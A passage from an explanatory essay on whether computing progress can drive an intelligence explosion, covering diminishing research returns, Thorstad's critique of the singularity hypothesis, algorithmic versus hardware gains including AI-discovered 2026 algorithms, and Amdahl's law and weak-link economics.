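The logarithm depends heavily on the even spread of difficulties. If harder problems are more common, with 10 that take a day, 20 that take ten days, 40 that take 100 days and so on, each doubling in the number of solutions takes about 20 times the work. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.23. Returns also diminish more slowly if harder problems are more valuable. Nobody has measured how difficulty is spread across the unsolved problems of a real field, and doing so would be hard because a problem's difficulty usually becomes clear only when somebody solves it.

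In a companion essay looking for examples, Cotton-Barratt expected returns to be higher than the law predicts early in a field and lower near its end. He noted that Wagner-Döbler's square-root relationship for young fields fits this, but he was unsure whether the number of first-rate contributors measures progress well. If historians remember about the same number of leading figures from each generation, the count of first-rate contributors will level off even when discovery does not.

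In a more recent example, the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. According to figures cited in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Harder problems may not be the only reason, since regulators now demand more evidence and new drugs have to compete with older ones.

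### Complexity and the number of researchers

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave another reason for slowing progress in their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They thought that AI with human abilities would require a deep understanding of human thought, which faster hardware would not provide. Kurzweil replied that the brain repeats the same structures many times, so scientists do not have to understand every detail separately.

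Rescher described a similar tendency for scientists to try simple theories first and move to more complicated ones when new observations rule out the simple ones. But a new idea can remove complications, and the *Epistemetrics* review gave electromagnetic theory, which united electricity, magnetism and light, as a possible example. Developers of language models have also avoided the brake that Allen and Greaves described, by training programs on large amounts of text and getting useful abilities without first working out how people think.

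The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the slowdown more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing the percentage growth of an output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working to improve it. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, research productivity for chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so doubling the number of transistors every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

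This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the number added each year rose about three-million-fold. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose about 165,000-fold, even though research productivity fell 18-fold in percentage terms.

Bloom and colleagues had good reason to use percentages, because several theories of economic growth assumed that a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth, and the history of chips contradicts this. But their figures do not show that an engineer in 2014 contributed less than one in 1971, and they are compatible with explosive growth. Effort rose 18-fold while the transistor count rose three-million-fold, so the count rose roughly as the fifth power of effort. That is close to the hypothetical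 case above (a = 5), in which growth is explosive for any b above 0.2.

### How a logarithm weakens the feedback

Edward Felten, a computer scientist, applied diminishing returns to self-improving machines in a post for Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy. Computer chess programs had gained Elo points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while both the speed of computers and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were like playing better chess. If a machine's intelligence is M and it improves at a rate proportional to log M, then

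dM/dt = c log M

and M grows roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. When M reaches a million, the machine is improving only twice as fast as when M was a thousand. This growth is slower than in any of the power-law cases for V = W, however small b is.

Felten admitted that nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess, though he found the comparison very plausible. He was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. One plausible model without an explosion is enough to refute "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely.

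Felten's result, that logarithmic returns stop the acceleration, also depends on using the same quantity, M, for what a machine has learned and for how capable it is. In Moravec's first model, each step in knowledge (W) multiplies speed (V), so V = exp(W). If the rate of discovery is then proportional only to the logarithm of speed, dW/dt = W. Knowledge still grows exponentially, and speed grows as a double exponential, the same kind of curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data.

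Rescher's law restricts growth more than this, because each step takes more information than the one before. Suppose that computers gather information at a rate proportional to their speed, dI/dt = V, and that knowledge is its natural logarithm, W = ln I. Suppose also that V = exp(gW), where g measures how much each step in knowledge adds to speed. Then

dI/dt = Iᵍ

If g = 1, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, and knowledge grows linearly. If g is above 1, both become infinite by a finite date, and if g is below 1, progress in knowledge keeps slowing. An explosion is possible under Rescher's law, but only if each step in knowledge raises speed by more than it raises the work needed for the next step.

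Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who is skeptical of an intelligence explosion, argued from experience in *When Machines Improve Machines*, pointing out that engineers already use the latest machines to build the next ones. He quoted the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use its faster chips to run simulations and design programs for later chips. This feedback has not caused runaway growth at Intel, and in 2010 Naam observed that the company was growing more slowly as it got larger. Vinding added that if there were a million times as many programmers, they would soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

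Intel's history shows that machines can help design machines for decades without an explosion, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did all the designing. In Moravec's model of people and computers doing research together, growth also looks much like Moore's law until the computers overtake the people.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad combined several of these arguments against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than any person. He stressed how much growth this requires. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Most supporters of the hypothesis therefore assume growth faster than exponential, which has to continue while intelligence rises by several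 orders of magnitude.

Fast growth often ends sooner than people expect. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 a well-known model of its accelerating growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concluded that supporters must show why fast growth would last, as well as that it is happening today.

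He gave several reasons to expect that it would not. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, leaving even a cleverer angler with only the difficult ones. A single slow step can also hold back the rest. If nine tenths of a program's work became instantaneous, the program would run only ten times faster. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten atoms across, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars.

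Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware capacity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he found hard to believe. He also relied on the study by Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear improvement.

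Thorstad objected to Chalmers's proportionality thesis on the ground that the comparison between Turing and an average person concerns only the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also objected that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had offered different evidence, claiming that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, more capable designers should make the doublings come faster. According to Harris's *Summary*, an outline of the paper, Thorstad answered that the effort had been growing all along.

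A good answer to the fishing argument is that the number of researchers can also grow. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going through an 18-fold fall in research productivity by hiring more people. Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face the same difficult problems as human ones, but a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. As Thorstad acknowledged, some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity; the model by Davidson and colleagues is one of them. Harder problems do not rule out an explosion if the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

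His comparison between transistors and intelligence is also less decisive than it looks, because intelligence has no agreed unit. A thirty-three-million-fold rise in intelligence sounds absurd if measured on a scale like IQ, but not if measured by the number of positions a chess program can examine. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that even a small gain on a measured scale can have large practical effects.

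Objections based on factories, electricity and physical limits are harder to answer, because a shortage of computers would also limit the number of AI researchers. Thorstad's case is therefore strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a shorter burst. He granted that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what people already know, and Chalmers needed his thesis to hold only over a limited range. The growth rate of the world economy has also risen rapidly in the past, as Vinding accepts, though he doubts that another explosion is coming.

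Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and nobody has shown that the feedback would stay strong enough for long enough to cause one. His arguments justify doubt about the prediction more than confidence that growth will remain slow.

### Steady progress from growing computing

Even if returns are logarithmic, progress can continue at a roughly constant rate as long as effort grows exponentially. Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with medical research. If spending rises by 3 percent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. If people gain six months of healthy life per decade over that time, each doubling brings roughly 14 more months.

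Computing has grown much faster than medical spending. The computing power of AI chips sold is currently growing 2.5-fold a year, which amounts to a tenfold rise in about two and a half years. A field with logarithmic returns would gain one equal step with each tenfold rise. If computing grew as a double exponential, as Kurzweil expected, even its logarithm would grow exponentially.

The steady pace depends on the input continuing to grow. Rescher expected that societies would eventually stop increasing their spending on science. He calculated that with constant spending, information accumulates at a constant rate and knowledge grows only as the logarithm of time. The same holds for a laboratory that buys the same amount of computing every year. Its total computing grows tenfold between year 1 and year 10, but the next tenfold increase takes until year 100, and the one after that until year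 1,000.

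## The view that better methods matter more than faster machines

A laboratory that can't afford more computing can still look for a better method. Sorting shows how much time this can save. A simple way to sort n records compares each record with every other, which takes about n² steps, or a trillion for a million records. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half and then merges the sorted pieces, which takes about n log₂n steps, or 20 million. Suppose an old computer runs merge sort at 10 million steps per second, while a new one, 1,000 times faster, runs the simple method. The old computer finishes in 2 seconds and the new one in 100.

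If computers double in speed every two years, they become about a thousand times faster in 20 years. At that rate, the simple method would need about 31 years of hardware progress to match merge sort on a million records, and about 50 years on a billion. Many computer scientists conclude from cases like this that better methods deserve more credit than faster hardware for what computers can do.

### Constant gains and changes in growth

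Some improvements save the same multiple at every problem size. Others change how fast the cost grows as the problem gets larger.

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, taught the first kind to MIT students by speeding up a program that multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. The running times, which Gu, in *Algorithm Engineering*, traces to a dissertation by Tao Schardl, all come from one machine:

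| Version of the program | Seconds | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| C, a language closer to the hardware | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops reordered to suit the memory | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler's optimizations switched on | 55 | 385 |
| Work shared among 18 processor cores | 3.0 | 6,921 |
| Data split into blocks, several numbers handled at once | 0.39 | 53,292 |

In one test, the running time fell from nearly six hours to less than half a second. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a smaller test in which a standard library multiplied tables of 1,000 rows over 3,000 times faster than a plain Python loop.

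Every version in Leiserson's example does about 137 billion multiplications and additions, because the method takes n³ steps. The 53,000-fold gain allows a table 38 times larger in each direction. After that, a machine 1,000 times faster allows a table ten times larger in each direction, as it would have with the Python version. In the formula for power-law returns, R = aCᵏ, tuning raises a but does not change k. The gain is also hard to repeat, because the final version already runs at 42 percent of the machine's peak speed.

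Replacing an n² method with an n log n method increases the benefit of every later improvement in hardware. If a computer can sort a million records in a given time with merge sort, one 1,000 times faster can sort about 680 times as many in the same time, compared with about 32 times as many for a simple n² method.

The change is even larger when a method replaces exponential growth in running time with a power of n. One example is arranging n records in a search tree so that the most common lookups take the fewest steps. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), the obvious approach takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose running time grows as n³, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that takes n log n steps. The number of records a computer can arrange in a given time went from growing with the logarithm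 of its speed to growing almost in proportion to it.

A constant gain can still be worth more in practice than a lower exponent. Theorists have methods for multiplying tables in fewer than n^2.372 steps, which for 4,096 rows would mean almost 200 times fewer steps if the constants were equal. But the constants are so large that, to Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, nobody has written a working program for these methods.

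### How much methods have improved

The best-known evidence that better methods matter more than faster machines comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as how much of each product a factory should make, under a set of limits. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 with the computers and methods of the time. By 2003 it took about a minute. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold gain to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better methods.

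In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that better algorithms had vastly outdone faster processors in many areas, and used linear solvers as evidence. Sherry and Thompson objected that this was a single example and set out to find how typical it was. They collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family included all the methods that solve the same problem exactly. They then compared each family's average yearly gain with the gain in processor performance between 1978 and 2017.

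| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14 percent gained more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because someone replaced an exponential method. The median family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items. So hardware has helped more than better methods on most textbook problems at the sizes people usually face, and linear programming is unusual.

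The survey could overstate or understate the gains from better methods. The first method in a family is often one that nobody would run on a million items, so a gain measured from it can exaggerate the practical improvement. But the survey counts only methods that reduce the growth of the worst-case running time. It leaves out tuning like Leiserson's, approximate methods, and programs that got much better on typical problems without a better guarantee, the source of much of the progress in linear programming. Sherry and Thompson checked whether methods with slower growth tend to have larger constants. In the 65 percent of families for which they could count the steps, the constants had hardly changed on average.

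Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, instead surveyed practical programs in six areas in 2013, including chess, Go and factoring large numbers. She estimated that better methods had contributed at least half as much to progress as hardware, and at most about as much. Grace also found that progress looked faster when people picked their test problems after the fact. This is a reason to discount Grötschel's example, which became famous because the gain was so large.

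In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of special chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020 Michael Hippke slowed down a modern chess program to simulate older hardware, and estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. If he is right, desktop computers were fast enough to match Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, but no one had yet written a good enough program.

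### The theory results of autumn 2026

In October 2026, AI models found faster methods for several problems whose running times researchers had been unable to improve for decades. These results show that slowing the growth of running time with input size can bring little or no speedup in practice.

A 3-SAT puzzle has n on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, while the best earlier methods needed about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 switches, those methods reduce the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 400 billion, but the growth is still exponential, as the exponential time hypothesis predicts.

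Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explained one form of the new method using three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or 2 is on" and "switch 2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one cannot get this number by counting the settings that obey each rule separately and multiplying.

The method adds an adjustable number T and, in the second rule, replaces switch 2 with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then equals 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts, one with 3 good settings and one with 1, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so following it back to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle.

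For a large puzzle, the line becomes a more complicated curve, and the method calculates it at several positions of the dial where the puzzle almost splits into small groups of switches. The work per position stays below exponential because each group makes up a smaller fraction of the puzzle as the puzzle grows. The best version for puzzles with few rules per switch takes about 2 to the power n/√(log n) steps, apart from constants. Because √(log n) grows without limit, this number eventually falls below any exponential, which makes the hypothesis false.

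The new algorithm is no faster on any problem of practical size. OpenAI did not state the constants in its bounds. Dias and Lima calculated that if the constant in the exponent of the general bound were 3, the method would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For puzzles with few rules per switch, they took the constants from OpenAI's proof and found no guaranteed saving until the number of switches and rules passes 2 to the power of a billion.

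Anthropic's method has the same problem. Majdoddin (2026) showed in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that neither this method nor any known variant can beat the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Improving the constants would not remove this obstacle, because it comes from the structure of these methods. Existing programs solve many practical 3-SAT problems quickly, although they fail on some fairly small ones.

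Even without the constants, the new methods would barely change the returns to speed. With a method that takes 2^(n/√(log n)) steps, a machine 1,000 times faster could solve a puzzle with about 50 more switches if it started from a trillion, and about 150 more if it started from 10¹⁰⁰, compared with ten more for a 2ⁿ method. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proposed returning to a 1990 hypothesis that the new methods do not contradict. It rules out any method that takes 2 to the power n^c steps, where c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. If it is true, the size of puzzle that a computer can solve will never grow much faster than the logarithm of its speed.

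Brunner and colleagues showed that many results built on the old hypothesis still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For example, finding the shortest round trip through n points on a map should still take roughly 2 to the power √n steps. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the exponential time hypothesis, was more hopeful. In an interview carried by The Standard, he called the refutation a theoretical result but thought it could allow much more efficient computing in many situations.

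3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades researchers had found only small savings. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method saves less than 2 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of steps would halve only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. A machine 1,000 times faster can handle a list 31.67 times longer with the new exponent, compared with 31.62 times longer with the old one.

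The method also applies to many other problems. Theorists had shown that both 3SUM and the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network could be translated into a question about triangles in networks. They had meant this as evidence that the triangle question was hard. Claude's algorithm solves a version of that question faster by calculating only the needed entries in the product of two long, thin tables. Because of the translations, the other problems can now be solved faster too, including comparing the structures of RNA molecules. All these gains are equally tiny for now, but any improvement to the triangle method will also speed up the solutions to the other problems.

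Faster methods for computing the Fourier transform, which separates a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, can save a great deal of work or almost none. The obvious method takes n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes n log n steps, about 30 million times fewer for a billion measurements, and made much of digital signal processing practical. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a method that takes n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. For a billion measurements, the fast Fourier transform needs about 30 billion steps, and the new method would save a hundredth of one step. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who blogs about complexity theory, did not expect anyone to use it in practice soon, but thought that people would eventually find uses for the ideas behind such results.

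Seven weeks later, OpenAI reduced the number of steps to about n√(log n). For a billion measurements, that is about 5.5 times fewer than n log n, again ignoring constant factors. At that size, the new method will be faster in practice only if programmers can keep its constant factor below about 5.5 times that of the existing method, which they have had sixty years to tune.

### Proved limits on efficiency

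Better methods can't keep reducing the number of steps in a calculation forever. In sorting, for example, a list of n records has n! possible orders, and each comparison of two records has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Sorting a million records this way therefore takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort takes about 20 million steps, so no better method can bring another 50,000-fold gain. Sherry and Thompson suggested that some algorithm families in their survey had stopped improving because they were already the best possible.

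Such proofs apply only to a particular way of computing. If the records are whole numbers in a small range, a program can count how often each number occurs without comparing any two of them, and the number of steps then grows only as n. Similarly, theorists had proved that 3SUM needs n² steps if a method only tests the signs of certain sums of three numbers, but the proof does not cover the 2026 algorithm, which does other things with the numbers. OpenAI's second Fourier result came with a proof that its step count, about n√(log n), is the best possible for methods that use only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers.

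In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a much stronger limit, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had tried to prove since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine products that each take one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A table with 30 rows has about 10³² products. Because of the subtractions, a centuries-old method can find the determinant in about 10,000 multiplications, while the best general method for the permanent takes about 30 billion steps.

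VP ≠ VNP means that any method for computing the permanent using only additions, subtractions and multiplications must need a number of operations that grows faster than n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. Returns to speed for this calculation will therefore be worse than any power law, whatever methods people or machines discover.

This limit applies only to exact answers. Since 2004, theorists have had a method that estimates the permanent of a table without negative numbers, to any chosen accuracy, in time that grows only as a power of n. The limit also does not cover methods that work on individual bits. The corresponding question for all computer programs, P versus NP, remains open.

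### Efficiency lost in ordinary software

Most software runs far from these limits, and much of it has become less efficient. In 1995 the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster, an observation now known as Wirth's law. He wrote that a text editor had once needed only 8,000 bytes of memory, and that newer ones needed 100 times as much. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in 2000 that as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up whatever is available.

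According to course slides from MIT (2024), the Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory, and many programs of that time would not have fitted into it without intense tuning. As computers improved, programmers could give up some of the extra speed for other benefits. Leiserson called performance the currency of computing because people trade it for programs that are more reliable, easier to change or able to run on different machines. The Python program in his example is 53,000 times slower than the tuned one, but it takes a few minutes to write.

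Faster hardware brings less benefit when software uses more operations for the same task. If a computer becomes 1,000 times faster but a program needs 30 times as many operations, the task runs only about 33 times faster, which is close to the square root of the hardware gain. Taken literally, Wirth's law means that tasks take longer on newer computers. That may be true of starting a word processor, but it is false of scientific software such as the accelerator simulations at Oak Ridge, whose performance improved more than the hardware's did.

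Programmers can also recover the lost speed when it matters. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a company whose recommendation program took about a second to respond. Rewriting it in C cut the time to less than a hundredth of a second, too short for a user to notice. The method still took exponential time, but the company had so few data points that the constant factor mattered more than the growth rate.

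### Methods that need fast machines

The main objection to ranking methods above machines is that many good methods work well only on fast machines. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this had happened repeatedly in AI. Building human knowledge into programs helped at first, but in the long run, general methods that could use more computing, above all search and learning, did far better. In chess, for example, researchers had tried to capture how masters think, but Deep Blue won with massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

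How much a better method helps depends partly on the size of the problem, and faster computers make larger problems practical. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n^1.5. Both take a trillion steps when n is a million, and the new method is faster only above that size. On a computer that does a million steps per second, a trillion steps take about 12 days, so most people would never have a reason to switch. At a billion steps per second they take 17 minutes, and anyone with a larger problem benefits from switching. Sherry and Thompson's data show the same effect. For finding the nearest match to an item in a collection, the methods discovered over the years give a 15-fold gain with 100 items and about a four-million-fold gain with 100 million. Only people whose computers can hold and process the larger collection get the larger gain.

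Sutton's lesson doesn't fit every case. John von Neumann devised merge sort in 1945, when hardly any computers existed, and it needs fewer steps than the simple method even for a list of ten records. Hippke's chess result is less clearly an exception. The modern program would have run well on a 1994 desktop, but developers of modern chess programs find improvements by playing thousands of test games for each small change, on many computers at once. They probably could not have developed the program with 1994 hardware.

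*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, generalized this to explain why methods and hardware often improve at similar rates. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which take too much computing to explore on current machines. Faster hardware lets people explore more of them, and some turn out to work. Computers have kept getting better at doing many things at once but not at doing one thing after another, so the post made the testable prediction that parallel algorithms would keep improving at their old pace while serial ones would improve more slowly.

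Sherry and Thompson's survey suggests that the explanation works better for some problems than for others. During the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time. That share fell in later decades, even though computers became thousands of times faster. Researchers can find and prove many textbook algorithms on paper, so faster computers help them little, while developers of chess programs and AI systems have to run their ideas to see whether they work. The algorithms of autumn 2026 do not fit neatly into either group, because they solve textbook problems but came from AI models that needed enormous amounts of computing to train.

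## The view that data, experiments and use set the limit

A computer can sort a list or check a proof without new information, but to find out whether a drug prolongs life, researchers need patients and have to wait to see how long the patients live. People who hold the fourth view think that most scientific questions resemble the drug trial. They argue that computing adds to knowledge only if somebody applies it to a question that calculation can settle and has the data to settle it. Otherwise, progress is limited by slower steps such as collecting data and running experiments, because better algorithms and faster machines speed up only the calculations.

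### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors help little if a program must do many of its steps one after another. The same reasoning applies to any project with a fast part and a slow part. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and computation takes up a fraction p of it. A computer s times faster cuts the computation to p/s and leaves the rest, 1 − p, as it was. The speedup, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

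S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-month project has six months of computation and four months of laboratory work, so that p = 0.6. A computer 1,000 times faster would cut the computation to about four hours. The laboratory work would still take four months, so the project would run about 2.5 times faster. A computer a million times faster would save only another four hours.

| Share of time spent computing | Computer 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
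|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

This limit is stricter than Rescher's logarithm, under which every tenfold rise in effort still adds something. For small improvements in computing speed, Amdahl's law resembles power-law returns with an exponent of p, but the exponent falls toward zero as the computer gets faster. If the slow share stays fixed, none of the models above can produce an explosion of knowledge. With p = 0.6, discovery never exceeds 2.5 times its starting rate, so knowledge grows at most linearly, even if each advance in knowledge multiplies computer speed.

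Robb Lutton, whose company had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years, commented on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin. Lutton wrote that processor speeds were doubling about every two years, but his jobs doubled in speed only about once a decade because memory and disks improved more slowly. If only the processor had improved, these figures would fit Amdahl's law with the processor taking up about half of the original running time.

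In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people seldom use a faster machine to finish the same job sooner. They spend about as long as before and take on a bigger job. If the researchers above still compute for six months and work in the laboratory for four, they get 1,000 times as much computation done. The old machine would have needed 6,000 months for it, plus the four in the laboratory, so by Gustafson's measure the speedup is about 600:

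S = (1 − p) + ps

Here p is the share of time spent computing on the new machine. The result is the amount of work done, and what people learn from that work depends on the problem.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed question, such as whether a certain drug shrinks a certain tumor, while Gustafson's law applies when a bigger calculation gives a better answer and the rest of the work does not grow with it. The rest of the work often does grow, because a more detailed simulation needs more measurements to start from and to check against. If the laboratory work has to grow in proportion to the computation, the researchers can do only 2.5 times as much of both in ten months, the same gain that Amdahl's law gives.

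### Weak links in research and in the economy

Economists similarly ask how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Two laboratories working on separate problems are substitutes, since more results from one can make up for fewer from the other. Steps in the same project are usually complements. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of research that consists of summarizing papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarizes every paper instantly, people still have to pipette the fluids before they can write the next paper.

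The difference depends on which kind of average one takes. Suppose two inputs both start at 1 and one improves 100-fold. If they are perfect substitutes, output is their ordinary average, 50.5. If they are complements in the way that Amdahl's law assumes, output is their harmonic mean, 2/(1 + 1/100), or 1.98. With complements, even an infinite improvement in one input would only double output.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) based a model of research on such averages. He used as evidence his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Inputs were complements in all of them, and in the median field they combined roughly as a harmonic mean. But Jones and Ahmadpoor compared people with different abilities, not machines with different speeds, so their result is only indirect evidence about computing.

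In Jones's main example, a third of the research budget goes to machines, materials and buildings. If all of these became infinitely productive, progress per dollar would speed up 2.25 times, compared with only 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. The gain is larger because the laboratory can use the freed third of its budget to hire 50% more people for the slow tasks. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, and telescopes, centrifuges and buildings stay as they are, the gain falls to 1.44 times.

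Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the falling productivity of research, calls the slow steps "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the best-known example, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines would not have saved it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones noted that people are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, although they have 100 million times more transistors on their desks. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion very quickly.

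Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily other tasks can replace them. When σ = ½, the formula gives Amdahl's limit. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and with that σ, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise output by less than 20 percent. Charles Jones said in slides for a talk that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong might have only modest effects. If each link accounts for a twentieth of spending, the formula gives a 2.3-fold gain at σ = 0.3 and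 a 6.7-fold gain at σ = ½.

These results depend heavily on σ. At σ = ¾, infinite cognitive work would raise output 3.4-fold, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite. These gains are one-time improvements from doing existing tasks better, and they exclude any discoveries the extra cognitive work might produce.

Jones and Tonetti's history of US business gives more direct evidence that where people use machines matters at least as much as how fast the machines are. They studied the part of growth since 1950 that more workers and more equipment do not explain. If machines had improved just as quickly but never taken over new tasks, at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared. If tasks are even harder to substitute for one another (σ = 0.1), the loss is at least 57 percent. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic".

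### Questions that thinking can't settle

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made a non-mathematical case for experiments in *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium. He imagined that an AI smarter than any human appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Others had predicted that such an AI would work out protein folding within hours, order custom proteins by email and have a working nanomachine a few days later. Kelly thought they were confusing intelligence with work. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

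He argued that no amount of reading will reveal how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years, and researchers cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulation of the cell could run much faster, but researchers would have to test it against real cells, which still live at their normal pace. He added that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

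The last claim goes too far, because researchers sometimes have the facts but lack the idea. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei nevertheless accepts much of Kelly's argument. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he expects factors other than intelligence to limit very capable AI in the same way. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery take time to respond, and each experiment often depends on the result of the one before. He also lists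 a lack of data, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

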